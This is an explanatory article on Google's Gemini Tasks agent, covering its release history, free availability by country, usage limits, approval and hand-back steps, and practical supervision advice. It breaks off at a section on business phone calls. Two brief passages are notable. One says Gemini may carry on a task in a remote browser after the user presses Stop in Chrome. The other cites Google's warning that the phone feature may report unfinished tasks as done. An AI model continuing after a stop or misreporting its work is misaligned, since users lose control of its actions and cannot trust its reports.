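# Google's Gemini Tasks: the AI agent made free in six countries in November 2026

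## What the task mode is and how it came to be free

Tasks is a mode of Gemini, Google's AI app, in which Gemini carries out errands instead of only answering questions. It can phone a garage for an appointment, search old bills for the cause of a high one, or buy a phone charger. The user turns it on with a switch above the typing box, from Chat to Task. Google launched this agent in May 2026 as Gemini Spark and at first offered it only to a few testers and to people on its most expensive subscription. On November 17, 2026 the company made it free in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, and in early December it added 184 more markets. (Google Tasks, an older to-do list app, is a separate product.)

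### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers questions with text. Someone who asks one about a check-engine light may get a list of likely faults, the addresses of nearby garages and a script for the phone call, but still has to make the call. An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a browser, a phone line or an email account.

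Both can use the same kind of language model, but the software around it differs. In an agent, the model can produce commands as well as sentences, for example to search the map for dealerships, open an email or dial a number. The surrounding software, called a harness, runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next command. This repeats until the errand is finished, the agent gets stuck, or the user steps in. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), the post that introduced Spark, the agent ran at launch on the Gemini 3.5 model and Google's Antigravity harness.

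Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who runs the Gemini app, gave an everyday example of its use in November. The check-engine light had come on in his family's minivan, a 2019 Honda Odyssey, and he asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book a service appointment early on Friday. According to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026), Gemini found the dealerships in Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to Woodward's calendar, all in less than five minutes. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) notes that Gemini checked Google Calendar to find a time when he was free.

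None of these steps is hard on its own. *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (Technopolis News, 2026) called them "basic secretarial work", which is about right. The difficulty is that each step depends on the one before. If Gemini misreads the calendar, it can handle the phone call perfectly and still book a useless appointment. Woodward's story illustrates the process, but it is a single success picked by the executive in charge of the product, so we can't infer from it how often the process works.

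Gemini needs access to other services to do any of this. It can use a connector, a direct software link that lets it read or change data in another app without using the app's screen. Gmail and Docs were part of Spark from the start, and in May Google announced links to the design tool Canva, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart. Where no connector exists, the agent can open a website in a browser and click through it much as a person would. According to Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Gemini asks the user to take over when the browser needs an action from them. This hand-back may come at a sign-in page or at the Buy button.

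Most of this runs on Google's computers, so the agent keeps working after the user locks their phone or closes their laptop. A task can also repeat on a schedule, unlike an ordinary chat.

### From Spark to Tasks

Google had already tried much of Spark's basic design in Gemini Agent, an experimental web tool for American adults on the AI Ultra plan. Google's *Release Notes* (2026), a dated log of changes to the app, list it under November 18, 2025. Gemini Agent broke a complex request into smaller steps, used Gmail, Calendar and live web browsing to carry them out, and asked for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase.

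Google introduced Spark on May 19, 2026, at I/O, its annual developer conference. Its examples resembled office work: checking each month's credit card statement for new or hidden subscription fees, pulling deadlines out of school emails into a daily digest, and turning scattered meeting notes into a document and a covering email. Google added phone calls later.

US subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top plan, got Spark before AI Pro subscribers did. At launch Google promised it to "trusted testers" that week and to US Ultra subscribers the week after. The May 19 entry in the release notes and Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026) give the same order. Reports from the time agree: Thurrott, a technology news site, found the beta open to US Ultra subscribers a week after the conference, and Techlicious, a consumer technology site, told readers that the new $100-a-month Ultra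 plan was the only way to get it. 蕃新聞's *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (2026), a Taiwanese report that relays The Verge, instead says that subscribers to both plans were using Spark in May. It probably merges the two stages, since both plans included the agent by November.

On June 30 Google brought Spark to its Mac app, again for Ultra subscribers, where it could organize folders and work with files on the computer. On July 24, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reported that AI Pro subscribers in the US were getting Spark, along with Ultra subscribers in most other countries. Spark remained unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. Google must have widened access again after that, because HelenTech's *Google、Gemini の「タスク」を日本など 6 か国で無料化* (2026) lists AI Pro as the minimum plan in Japan just before the free release.

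The name changed in October. Li (2026), in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, reported on October 12 that Chat and Task buttons had appeared above the prompt box, and that Task was Gemini Spark. Users had previously reached Spark through a side menu. Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, noticed that Google had dropped the Spark name from the new button, although a notice in the app still read "A new home for Spark". Tasks remained a paid feature until the free release, five weeks after the name change, though some November coverage treats the two as one event.

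### What Google announced on November 17

Woodward (2026) made the announcement in a blog post, *Put Gemini to work for you*. The post's official summary lists free access in six countries, new features starting in the US, and deeper integration with Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Drive.

Anyone eligible in the six countries could now turn on the task mode without a subscription. Google said this applied to hundreds of millions of people.

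Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, found that Google's post never itemized the American features, though its footnotes and closing instructions supply most of the list. Gemini can phone businesses in most US states, and people with a US phone number on an eligible carrier can text it instructions. Users can also forward it an email to act on, a feature Google introduced with the words "Starting in the U.S." The post also covered card payments through the Agent Payments Protocol, an open set of rules, begun by Google, for proving that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Rijo found no statement of where payments would be available, so a reader in Toronto or Osaka could not tell from the announcement whether Gemini would pay for anything there.

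らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026), a Japanese report that reproduces several of the post's sentences, says Google links the time saved to Gemini's connection with the user's emails, calendar and payment methods. In one example of the Workspace integration, Woodward asked Gemini to look into a surprise electric bill of $389. Gemini used a saved password to log in to the utility's website, compared the bill with earlier ones in Woodward's email, and traced the cost to a heat pump that was switching on at around 4 p.m., when power was most expensive. In another, the user forwards school emails, and Gemini enters the dates in the calendar and points out clashes. A chatbot with no access to the mailbox could have offered only general advice on either problem.

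The post also described shopping errands. Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked Woodward about wattage and color, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay. It also added groceries to an Instacart order by text message, with a photo as a further instruction. On the same day, Google released its Wallet app for iPhones in the US. Rijo connected the two announcements, noting that Gemini's purchase receipts are meant to appear in Wallet.

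### What the $19.99 paid for

The $19.99 in Rijo's headline is almost certainly the monthly US price of Google AI Pro, the cheaper of the two subscriptions that had included Tasks, though the headline could be read as giving a price for Tasks itself. Google introduced AI Pro in the US at that price in May 2025, and Rijo writes that Google's October post mentioned only Pro and Ultra subscribers. Google's launch material for Spark presents it as one benefit of a subscription and lists no separate fee. This explanation of the headline is an inference from the matching prices, but no other reading fits.

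Pro subscribers who cancel their plan to save money would also lose its other benefits, such as higher limits on Gemini's stronger models. For someone who wanted only the agent, the lowest US price fell from $100 a month in May to about $20 in July, and to nothing by the middle of November.

### Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the reasons for going free

The free version runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google had released five days earlier. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, called it Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows", and the post's summary describes it as fast and cost-efficient. Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026) reports that Hydrogen puts speed ahead of deep reasoning, which Google leaves to its sibling models, Carbon and Argon. Hydrogen has four settings for how long it thinks before it responds, and it can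 take in up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) at once. It finishes some coding jobs up to 2.5 times faster than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

That last figure is for code, and Hydrogen can't shorten the time spent on hold with a dealership. Still, speed and cost matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. A chat answer may take one run of the model, whereas an errand can take dozens, each starting only after the previous one finishes, so any saving per run adds up.

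Google came close to confirming that the cheaper model made free access possible, but only for the next stage of the release. On December 2 (Kárník, 2026, *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích*), the company extended free access from the first six countries to 184 more markets. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported that Woodward attributed the extension to new Gemini models. The total of 190 "countries" in the headlines must include territories as well as states, since the United Nations has only 193 members and the UK and the whole of the EU are missing (Kowalski, 2026, *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*). Woodward hopes that Europe will be next.

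Google said its aim in November was for Gemini to "save you time and money". That is a reason to use the product, but it doesn't explain why Google stopped charging for it. Outside writers have suggested competition as a reason. *Nowe narzędzie Google już za darmo* (Gabiś, 2026) argued that Google was well behind OpenAI and tried to catch up by giving its tools away or selling them cheaply. This is a commentator's opinion, not based on inside information, but it fits the pattern of the price cuts.

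The size of the audience supports the same conclusion. In May Google counted more than 900 million monthly users of the Gemini app, up from 400 million a year earlier, and by November Rijo put the number above 1 billion. A feature limited to Ultra or Pro subscribers would have reached only a fraction of them. It seems likely, though Google hasn't said so, that the company wanted people to get used to delegating errands in its own app before they did so in a competitor's. Each errand that uses Maps, Calendar, Google Pay and Wallet also gives people a reason to keep using all four. According to Rijo, shops, local businesses and website operators may increasingly deal with Gemini instead of a customer.

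## Who can use it, and what a free account gets

Adults with a personal Google account can now use the task mode for free in most of the world outside Europe. The phone calls, text messages, forwarded emails and card payments that Google announced in November work only in the US. A paid subscription provides more frequent schedules, higher usage limits and a stronger model, but the same regional restrictions apply.

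### Availability by feature

Google set out most of the conditions in its release notes of November 17, which Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. According to the notes, card payments are available only to users in the US, a point Woodward's post left open. The table combines these notes with Rijo's list of restrictions and Google's help pages, and shows the conditions as of December 5, 2026.

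| Feature | Release began | Where | Plan | Age and account | Language | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task mode | Nov 17 (six countries); Dec 2 (184 more markets) | 190 countries and territories, without the UK or the EU | Free | 18+, personal | Not stated for free accounts | Gemini phone app, Mac app or website |
| Calls to businesses | Nov 17 | US, except five states | No subscription listed | 18+, personal, as for the task mode | Not stated | Not stated |
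| Texting Gemini | Nov 17 | US | No subscription listed | 18+, personal | English | Google Messages or iMessage, with a US number on an eligible carrier |
| Forwarding email | Nov 17 | US | No subscription listed | 18+, personal | English | Gmail, Apple Mail or Outlook |
| Card payments | Nov 17 | US | No subscription listed | 18+, personal | English | Web, Android or iPhone |

Free users in the US very probably get all four American features. Google usually names the plan when a feature requires a paid one, as it did in October when it gave Pro and Ultra subscribers a new model, but it mentions no plan in the November notes.

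Google's July help page, *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, says the task mode also requires users to turn on Keep Activity, the setting that saves their Gemini history, and excludes work and school accounts. *Gemini Tasks wordt gratis in 190 landen, maar komt niet naar Nederland* (Rietkerk, 2026) repeated the age and history requirements in December, so the free release did not remove them. If someone in a supported country can't find the switch from Chat to Task, the cause may be their account type, age or history setting, or the release may not have reached their account yet.

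It is less clear which languages the free mode supports. In July, Google offered the agent in every Gemini language to Ultra subscribers, but only in English to Pro subscribers in the US. The free mode is presumably not limited to English, since Japan and South Korea were among the first six countries and HelenTech gives the feature a Japanese name.

The device list comes from Google's October help page, which left out the Windows app Google released in September. Windows users can still open Gemini in a web browser.

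### What a Canadian gets

Canada has had the free mode since the first day but has none of the four American features, as NetNewsLedger, a news site in Thunder Bay, Ontario, reported in *Google brings AI business calls to Gemini Tasks, with Canadian rollout limited* (2026).

Suppose a driver in Thunder Bay sees a check-engine light, as Woodward did. Gemini can look up nearby garages in Google Maps, find a free morning in Google Calendar and write a list of questions for the mechanic. The driver still has to make the phone calls, the part of Woodward's errand that involved waiting on hold.

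The other three gaps matter less, because a Canadian can work around them:

- **Email:** connect Gmail and ask Gemini to find the message, instead of forwarding it.
- **Texting:** type the request into the Gemini app on the phone.
- **Payment:** let Gemini fill a shopping cart in its browser, then take over and enter the card details.

Canada may also have fewer connectors. Google says in *Meet Tasks in Gemini* that users can link more than 50 outside apps, but that availability varies by location, language and device. In October, Google offered most of them in English in the US, and only a selection in other English-speaking regions, Brazil and India. It listed OpenTable and Instacart for US English only when it added them in May. Canadians who want Gemini to order groceries can first check whether the app appears in Gemini's settings.

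A Canadian can't get the missing features by subscribing to AI Pro, because Google restricts them by country.

### The December extension

For many people in the 184 markets added on December 2, the main change was that they no longer needed a subscription. *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Google's dated log of the paid version, shows that Google began offering the agent to subscribers in most countries on June 17.

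According to the same log, Google excluded Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea in June, along with Hong Kong and much of Europe. It gave no reason. The first five got the paid version on July 14, and in November they and the US became the first countries where the agent was free.

Tasks can make business calls and purchases in the US. The extension to the new markets covered the task mode, and Google has announced no wider release of the American features. Simons's report on the extension lists calls and purchases among the things Tasks can do, so a reader in one of the new markets could easily expect to get them.

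### Why Europe is still waiting

Europe has been on every list of exclusions since June. Google's October help page listed the same exclusions as in July: the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. The UK was still excluded after the December extension, and Kárník reported that the whole European Economic Area was too. Rietkerk wrote that almost all of Europe lacked the feature. Neither report makes clear whether Nigeria is still excluded, so users there will have to check the app for the switch.

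Tasks isn't available in Europe, even to paying users. Rietkerk found that neither free nor paying users in the Netherlands get it, and that Google had given no date. Woodward wrote on X only that the company was "hoping to enable it for Europe next". Rietkerk doubted whether it would come at all, which seems too pessimistic given that post, though the post doesn't commit Google to a launch.

Google has given no reason for the delay. Woodward credited new models for the December extension. That explains why Google could serve more people, but not why it left out Europeans.

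Commentators have blamed European law. Simons mentioned privacy rules. iMagazine's *Gemini otrzymuje darmowy tryb zadań w tle* (2026), a Polish report published the day after the first free release, suggested three EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms. These are guesses, and some fit the list of countries better than others. The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act are not law in the UK, yet the UK is missing too. Data protection is a better candidate, because the UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. But South Korea, one of the first six countries, also has strict data protection law. If privacy law is the obstacle, the problem must be a particular requirement that no one has yet publicly identified.

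### The limits on a free account

Free users will probably notice the limit on schedules first. A schedule makes a task repeat at set times, or run when something happens. According to Kowalski, a free account's schedules can run at most once a day. In July, when only subscribers had the feature, Google's help page listed hourly schedules as well as daily, weekly, monthly and yearly ones.

One run a day is enough for a morning inbox summary or a weekly meal plan, but it is more limiting for watching prices. A free schedule checks an airfare once a day instead of hourly, so it could miss a fare that drops at noon and recovers by evening. Even paid schedules can start late, so Google advises against using Gemini to catch concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

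Up to 15 tasks can run at the same time. Google set this limit for subscribers, but Kárník and Rietkerk both repeat it in their reports on the free release, so it appears to apply to everyone. In April, Google allowed Ultra subscribers only three simultaneous tasks in the older Gemini Agent and gave other users no access to it. In July, subscribers could also have 50 active schedules. If a schedule comes due while 15 tasks are already running, Gemini skips it.

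Most households will never have 15 errands under way at once. They are more likely to reach the general usage limit, which is harder to predict. Until May, Google published daily prompt limits for many features. Since May 17, it has measured how much computing each adult uses, based on the complexity of the request, the features involved and the length of the conversation. The allowance, which is larger for subscribers, refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap.

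So nobody can say how many errands a free account allows. Renaming a calendar event might use very little of the allowance, while comparing a year of bills across several websites could use a great deal. Tasks and ordinary Gemini features share one allowance. Schedules don't run while the user is over the limit, so someone who uses up the weekly allowance by Thursday could miss Friday's briefing. Gemini warns users when they are close to the limit.

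Before the change in May, Google also warned that when capacity ran short, it might first cut the limits of people without a Pro or Ultra plan. It may well do the same now that many more people can run long tasks for free.

The last difference is the model. Free tasks run on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to Pro and Ultra subscribers, describing it as its model for the most complex tasks, such as analyzing a financial report or building a slide deck from scattered sources. The gap may be small for everyday errands such as booking a table, which takes many easy steps and can fail for reasons a stronger model can't do much about, such as a full restaurant.

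Free accounts include connectors and skills (saved instructions that Gemini can reuse). Google offers the menu for managing both on every plan, but the choice of apps depends on the country.

### Who still has a reason to pay

An American who subscribes to AI Pro only for Tasks can cancel and save $239.88 before tax over the next twelve months (12 × $19.99). Someone who subscribes to the $100-a-month Ultra plan only for Tasks would save $1,200. Pro subscribers in the US got the agent on July 16, so they had paid for only about four months of it, or roughly $80, when it became free. People who never planned to subscribe gain the agent but don't save any money.

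Some people still have good reason to pay. The clearest case is someone who relies on a scheduled task that runs several times a day, such as an hourly check of a shared inbox. Others keep hitting the usage limit, or have tasks that are closer to office projects than to errands and might benefit from Argon. The Ultra plan also includes 20 terabytes of storage and YouTube Premium, so a subscriber who uses both may find it worth the money even if Tasks is free.

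For everyone else, it makes sense to start with the free version. Google doesn't publish the limit as a number of errands, so the only good way to find out whether it is high enough is to use the agent for an ordinary week. Someone who regularly reaches the limit might need a subscription, but someone who reaches it once while trying out the new feature doesn't.

Subscribers who cancel should check their schedules afterward. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* says that after a cancellation, running tasks finish and schedules are paused but not deleted. Google wrote that in October, when cancelling meant losing the agent. Free accounts don't allow hourly schedules, so anyone who has one should expect to change it to a daily one.

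## Giving Gemini a task and following it to the end

The user starts a task by typing a request in ordinary words. Gemini then does most of the work, but it may ask for missing details, seek approval for some steps and leave others to the user. Google tells users that their active supervision is the most important protection against mistakes. Users do most of this supervision at the start, when Gemini asks its questions and reaches its first sign-in page, and at the end, when they check the result.

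### Connecting the right apps

After moving the switch from Chat to Task, a new user should check which apps Gemini can reach. On a computer, the list is under "Settings & help" and then "Connected Apps", though some accounts have a Personal Intelligence menu in between. Each app has its own switch, but a single connection covers all of Google Workspace. Gemini can look up public information in Google Search, Maps, Flights, Hotels and YouTube, but it needs permission to read anything personal, such as email.

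Owen (2026) reports in *What free Gemini Tasks means for your workday* that Gemini now connects with more than 60 apps. Most errands need only one or two, so a cautious user can start with those and easily add others later. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the older Gemini Agent prompted users to connect an app when a task required it, and Tasks probably works the same way.

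Someone with no particular errand in mind can type "interview me", and Gemini will help set up a first task in conversation.

### Saying what to do and where to stop

The user describes the errand in the text box and can attach files from their computer or Drive. Gemini has to ask about, look up or guess whatever the description leaves out. It asked Woodward about wattage and color before choosing a charger. But an agent can only ask about gaps it notices, so relying on its questions is risky.

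Suppose someone wants to have dinner with their sister. A vague instruction would be "Set up dinner with my sister next week." A precise one might be "Find two evenings from Monday to Thursday next week when my calendar is free from 6:30 to 9. Draft an email to my sister Ana offering both. Don't send it, don't book a restaurant, and don't move anything in my calendar."

| Open question | Vague instruction | Precise instruction |
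|---|---|---|
| Which evening? | Any of seven, at any hour | Two of four, but Gemini must decide whether a tentative event counts as busy |
| Who is the sister? | Gemini must work it out from contacts or old emails | Ana, though the address book may hold two Anas |
| What does "set up" include? | Perhaps an email, a calendar entry, a restaurant booking or all of these | One draft |
| What if something clashes? | Gemini might move the other event | It leaves the event alone |
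| When is the errand finished? | When the email goes out, when Ana replies, or when there is a table | When the draft is ready to read |

The precise version still leaves some guesswork. If a meeting across town ends at 6:15, the calendar looks free at 6:30 even though the user will be on a train. But the user can fix a wrong guess here with a minute of editing, while one made under the vague instruction could lead to an unwanted booking or confuse the user's sister.

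Most of the extra length covers what Gemini should not do. These limits are usually worth stating because the user knows which side effects would be annoying, and Gemini often can't predict them. Users who type the same limits every week can save them as a skill.

Google tells users to keep passwords and card numbers out of the task thread, the running conversation about a task, and to enter them directly on the web page when they're needed.

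### Watching the work

After Gemini receives a request, it shows the user its plan. The plan is worth reading carefully if the task involves a browser, because Gemini chooses which websites to use and may share the user's name, contact details or files with them.

The thread has a work panel beside it. Google's October help page, written when the agent still had the name Spark, describes four parts:

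- **Progress:** the steps that Gemini has finished, the current one and those still planned.
- **Files:** every file that Gemini has read or updated for the task, with a link to open it.
- **Schedules:** any repeating runs, which the user can pause or resume.
- **Skills & apps:** the tools in use, including a live view of Gemini's browser.

Checking the file list can help the user catch a misunderstanding early. If the task is to compare this year's electric bills and the list shows only last year's, the user can type a correction into the thread without starting over.

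When Gemini is working in the user's own Chrome browser, the Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing but not necessarily the task. Gemini may try to finish it another way, for instance in a browser on Google's computers. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in the task's own text box.

### Approving a step and taking one over

An approval and a hand-back both interrupt the errand. Gemini carries out a step itself once the user approves it, but leaves the user to do any step it hands back.

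Google designed Gemini to ask for approval before it sends messages, changes the user's data, submits web forms or buys something. It also asks before using "Sign in with Google" on a website. Owen notes that users can mark routine actions "Always allow". That seems reasonable for labeling newsletters, but it removes the last chance to spot a wrong name or date in replies to other people.

Gemini mostly hands a task back to the user at sign-in pages and wherever a site requires a password or payment details. If a site doesn't offer "Sign in with Google", Gemini will often stop and ask the user to log in. To take over, the user opens the browser view from the work panel, clicks "Take over task", completes the step and then clicks "Go back to Gemini". The task stays paused until then, so someone who starts one and leaves could return hours later to find that it stopped at a login page soon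 after they left.

This should happen less often on later visits. The browser on Google's computers saves cookies, small files that keep a user signed in, so the next task on the same site may not need a new sign-in. Google may delete them automatically to protect privacy, so a task that ran without stopping last month can stop this month for no visible reason. With permission, Gemini can also use passwords saved in Google Password Manager. Owen, citing The Verge, lists this among the features that started in the US in November, so users elsewhere will probably have to sign in manually more often.

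### Checking the result

The safest check is to open the app where the result should be. If Gemini reports that it moved a dentist appointment, the calendar will show whether it did. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists confirming unfinished tasks as done among the possible mistakes of its phone-screen feature. There is no obvious reason why tasks done by other routes would avoid this mistake.

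When Gemini changes something in Workspace, its confirmation includes a link to the item. Google describes no single undo command, so the user follows the link and reverses the change by hand. This takes seconds for one calendar event but much longer for forty renamed files, and it makes sense to try a large job on three files first. Google also asks users to report errors with a thumbs-down, according to Newsroom America.

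### Connectors, browsers and phone screens

Gemini acts in other services mainly through connectors, through browsers, or by tapping through a phone app's screen. Tasks uses the first two. The third is a separate feature of the Gemini phone app, though it is easy to confuse with Tasks.

A connector is usually the best option where one exists, because Gemini sends the request straight to the other app and can't misread a page or miss a button. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, found that Google's own services worked perfectly through connectors. Singh uses Tasks to draft Gmail replies, watch for expected emails and edit spreadsheets without knowing the formulas.

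Singh found connectors to other companies' apps more frustrating than screen control, which is surprising because a direct link should be more reliable than tapping. The connectors were probably more frustrating because they offer only the functions somebody built into them, while the screen offers everything a customer can do. Similarly, a tester at Zapier, which sells software for linking apps, used Gemini's chat mode to find event tickets through one connector and build a website through another, but still had to buy the tickets and publish the site by hand.

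A browser reaches far more services, because almost every business has a website. Gemini can use either of two:

- **The user's own Chrome on a desktop computer.** Gemini can use every site where the user is already signed in, so it meets fewer login pages. The computer has to stay awake. If it shuts down midway, Gemini may continue in the remote browser.
- **A remote browser on Google's computers.** It keeps working after the user closes the laptop, but it starts without the user's logins and so hands back more often.

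Chrome asks for permission the first time Gemini connects to it, and Gemini asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing. Browsing is the less reliable route because Gemini has to read each page and find the right button, and some websites block agents. Gemini can also run code on a remote computer for calculations such as adding up a year of bills.

Screen control works inside phone apps. Google announced it for certain Pixel and Samsung phones in February 2026, in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*. The user holds down the power button and asks for a ride home, for example, and Gemini opens a ride-hailing app in a virtual phone running on the real one. It taps and scrolls there while the user does something else. Google told app developers they don't need to do anything to support it, but it works only in selected apps.

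Google gives this feature its own settings and limits, and says Gemini uses a connector instead whenever one can do the job. Singh lists the UK among the places where the feature has reached the Pixel 10. Tasks hasn't launched there yet, which is further evidence that the feature isn't part of Tasks.

In Singh's test, Gemini compared Uber prices for a trip to the airport and confirmed there was no surge charge. It also filled a grocery cart and repeated an old coffee order, after some back-and-forth. It left the payment to Singh each time. This was only one reviewer trying a few everyday errands, and Google warns that Gemini may tap the wrong item, add the wrong quantity, or hand back a step it can normally do. An abandoned order can also leave items in the cart, so it is worth checking the cart before paying for the next order.

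### What Gemini can do in Gmail, Calendar and Drive

Workspace is where Tasks has the widest powers. The table follows Google's October list of supported actions.

| Service | Read | Create or change | Remove | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search messages, summarize threads | Draft, reply, forward, add labels | Archive newsletters, unsubscribe from mailing lists | Before sending |
| Calendar | Check events and find times that suit everyone | Add or move events, change locations, answer invitations | Cancel events | Under the general rule on changing data |
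| Drive | Search files, read their contents and details | Rename files | Delete files | Under the general rule on changing data |
| Docs | Read text and comments | Write documents, edit sections, add summaries and images | Delete the file through Drive | Always for shared documents |
| Sheets | Read data and comments | Build and format tables, write formulas | Delete the file through Drive | Always for shared spreadsheets |

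Gemini can also make presentations in Slides, take notes in Keep and manage the to-do list in the Google Tasks app.

Chat mode could already do some of this. In March, Google let Gemini search and summarize Gmail, Docs and Drive and manage calendar events in ordinary chats. The task mode can chain such actions. A user could ask it to find every email about a kitchen renovation, put the quotes into a spreadsheet and draft a reply to the cheapest builder. Doing this by hand means copying figures between windows for half an hour.

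Google's approval rules are less consistent than the approval column suggests. The general rule is that Gemini asks before "certain actions", such as changing the user's data. Google specifically requires users to review planned edits to shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suggests that Gemini may edit a private document without asking separately. The clearest exception is the to-do list, where Google warns that Gemini can make bulk changes to private items without confirmation. If someone types "clear out my old reminders", Gemini may remove some they wanted to keep.

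For anything hard to reverse, the user can add their own approval step, such as "list the files you want to delete and wait for my answer". This doesn't guarantee that Gemini will stop, but it makes stopping more likely.

Google may soon put the agent inside Gmail. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in October on unreleased code that would let users assign items from Gmail's AI Inbox to Gemini. Gemini would wait for confirmation before sending an email or marking an item as completed.

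### The $389 electric bill

Woodward's electric bill is the best published example of Gemini investigating a problem. Gemini attributed the cost to a heat pump that came on at around 4 p.m., during peak pricing. Peak pricing is part of a time-of-use plan, under which the electricity company charges more at busy hours and less at others, as PBS explains.

Newsroom America and Owen both describe Gemini reading past billing statements. *Watt-Seer*, a course project that used Gemini to study household energy, shows why those alone would hardly have been enough. From a photo of one household's bill, the project extracted the amount of electricity, the dates and the cost. Another household supplied hourly readings from its utility, which showed that it had used 237 kilowatt-hours on a single January day, an average of nearly 10 kilowatts. The project attributed this to a heat pump that had switched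 to plain electric heating during a cold snap.

A monthly total can't reveal what happens at 4 p.m., so Gemini probably also had readings by the hour, though neither account mentions them. The full diagnosis would take several records:

1. **Past bills** show whether the household used more electricity or paid more for each unit.
2. **Hourly readings** show when the extra use occurs.
3. **The rate plan** shows which hours are expensive.
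4. **A thermostat schedule or similar record** connects the extra use to the heat pump.

The last step is the weakest because an ordinary household meter records only the total for the house. A jump at 4 p.m. could also come from an oven, a water heater or a car charger. Gemini may have found something in Woodward's emails that pointed to the heat pump, but no such evidence appears in the accounts of the errand.

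The explanation also doesn't fully explain why one bill was a surprise. A heat pump that comes on at 4 p.m. every day raises every bill, so something must have changed, perhaps the weather, the thermostat settings or the rate plan.

A user with a similar bill can check the answer with arithmetic. Suppose the previous bill was $250, making the new one $139 higher, and power costs 45 cents per kilowatt-hour at peak times and 20 cents otherwise. A heat pump that draws 4 kilowatts during the peak period from 4 to 7 p.m. uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day in those hours, or 360 in a 30-day month. The extra 25 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $90. Even if the heat pump had run only at off-peak times the month before, the remaining $49 of the increase would need another explanation. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are on the bills and the rate plan.

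The user can also test Gemini's answer by setting the heat pump to stay off between 4 and 7 p.m. for two or three mild days, keeping other habits the same, and checking the hourly graph. If the jump disappears, Gemini probably named the right appliance. If it doesn't, the user has avoided paying a technician to inspect the wrong one.

A more specific instruction makes this easier. Instead of "Why is my bill so high?", the user could write, "Compare this bill with the last twelve. Put the kilowatt-hours, price per unit and total for each month in a spreadsheet, with a link to each bill. Say how much of the increase comes from higher use. Mark any guesses. Don't change my rate plan." The user can then check two or three rows against the original bills before trusting the rest.

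### Tasks that repeat

Google's examples of scheduled tasks include a daily news update at 8 a.m. and a notice with a revised itinerary whenever a flight is delayed. MobileSyrup's *Tasks in Gemini is now in Canada, can do your busywork* (2026) describes the mode as meant for long projects as well as recurring chores.

Scheduled tasks are harder to supervise because the user may be asleep when Gemini acts. Google warns that someone who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. The best candidates are therefore tasks that end in a summary or a draft. An error in a Friday email listing the week's unpaid invoices does little harm, but an error in reminders sent to customers could embarrass the user.

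Running a task once manually before scheduling it is sensible because it reveals any sign-in pages and lets the user fix a badly worded instruction before Gemini repeats it every morning. Google's help page is confusing about whether schedules run when the user's device is off, though it does state that tasks in the remote browser can continue. Anyone who depends on a morning briefing can check whether it still runs by leaving the computer off overnight.

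Turning the agent off pauses its schedules, and turning it back on resumes them automatically. A user who returns after a long break should therefore review the old schedules.

### Sending a task by text or email

In the US, a feature called Channels lets users start an errand without opening the Gemini app. According to Steele, users set up texting by going to Settings, then Channels, then "Text with Gemini", where they verify a phone number. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini is getting text message and email control through Channels*, adds that they must verify again after changing their phone or SIM card. The texts use RCS, the successor to SMS, and Google Voice numbers didn't yet support RCS in November.

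Users can text Gemini to start a task, check its progress, or ask a question about it. Texting is handy for a quick check from the supermarket but less suited to starting a complicated task, because people tend to leave out the limits when they type on a phone.

Gemini can also text the user first. *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration for delivery updates, price alerts* (Sood, 2026) describes a daily briefing and alerts about falling prices, package deliveries and subscription renewals. A test version of the Google Messages app has a button that opens the conversation with Gemini.

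To give Gemini a task by email, the user writes or forwards a message to gemini@google.com. Schenck reports a limit of ten attached files, but users can share more by linking to files in Google Drive. In Google's school-email example, the calendar entries were ready in under a minute. A forwarded email often contains more than the user cares about, so it helps to add an instruction at the top, such as "only add the dates for fourth grade".

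## Having Gemini phone a business

In the US, Gemini can phone a business to ask a question, get a price or make a booking. The user first approves the phone number and the details Gemini will share, and gets a summary and a transcript after the call. Gemini can't pay over the phone, so the user will still need to contact a restaurant that wants a deposit.

The calls use Duplex, Google's system for automated phone conversations with businesses. The Google Research post *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* (2026) covers Duplex's development from its first version in 2018 to Tasks.

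### Approving the number and the brief

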